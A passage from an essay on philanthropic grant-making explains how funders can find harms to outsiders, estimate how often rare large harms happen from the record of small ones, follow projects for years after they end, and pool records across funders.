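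Harms to outsiders need separate records, because grantees mostly report on the people they serve. The funder could pay someone independent to interview neighbours, officials and rival organisations, and to ask other groups whether they dropped similar plans when the grant was announced. Recording small harms also helps the funder estimate how often large ones occur. If 30 of 300 grants did more than 1 unit of harm, and the sizes followed a power law with an a of 1.3, about one grant in 4,000 would do more than 100 units. With an a of 1, it would be one in 1,000. Both estimates assume the same power law holds for harms much larger than any in the record, but they are more informative than a count of zero disasters.

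Finally, someone has to check for harm years after a project ends. Among drugs launched after 1960, a quarter of the first reports of harm came ten years or more after launch, so a review at the end of a two-year grant would miss many slow harms. Following every grant for ten years would be expensive, but a funder could follow a random sample closely and check the rest for obvious disasters. Funders could also pool their records. Ten funders with 300 disaster-free grants each can together rule out a disaster rate above 0.1%, which none of them could do alone, but only if they also share their records of grants that went badly.
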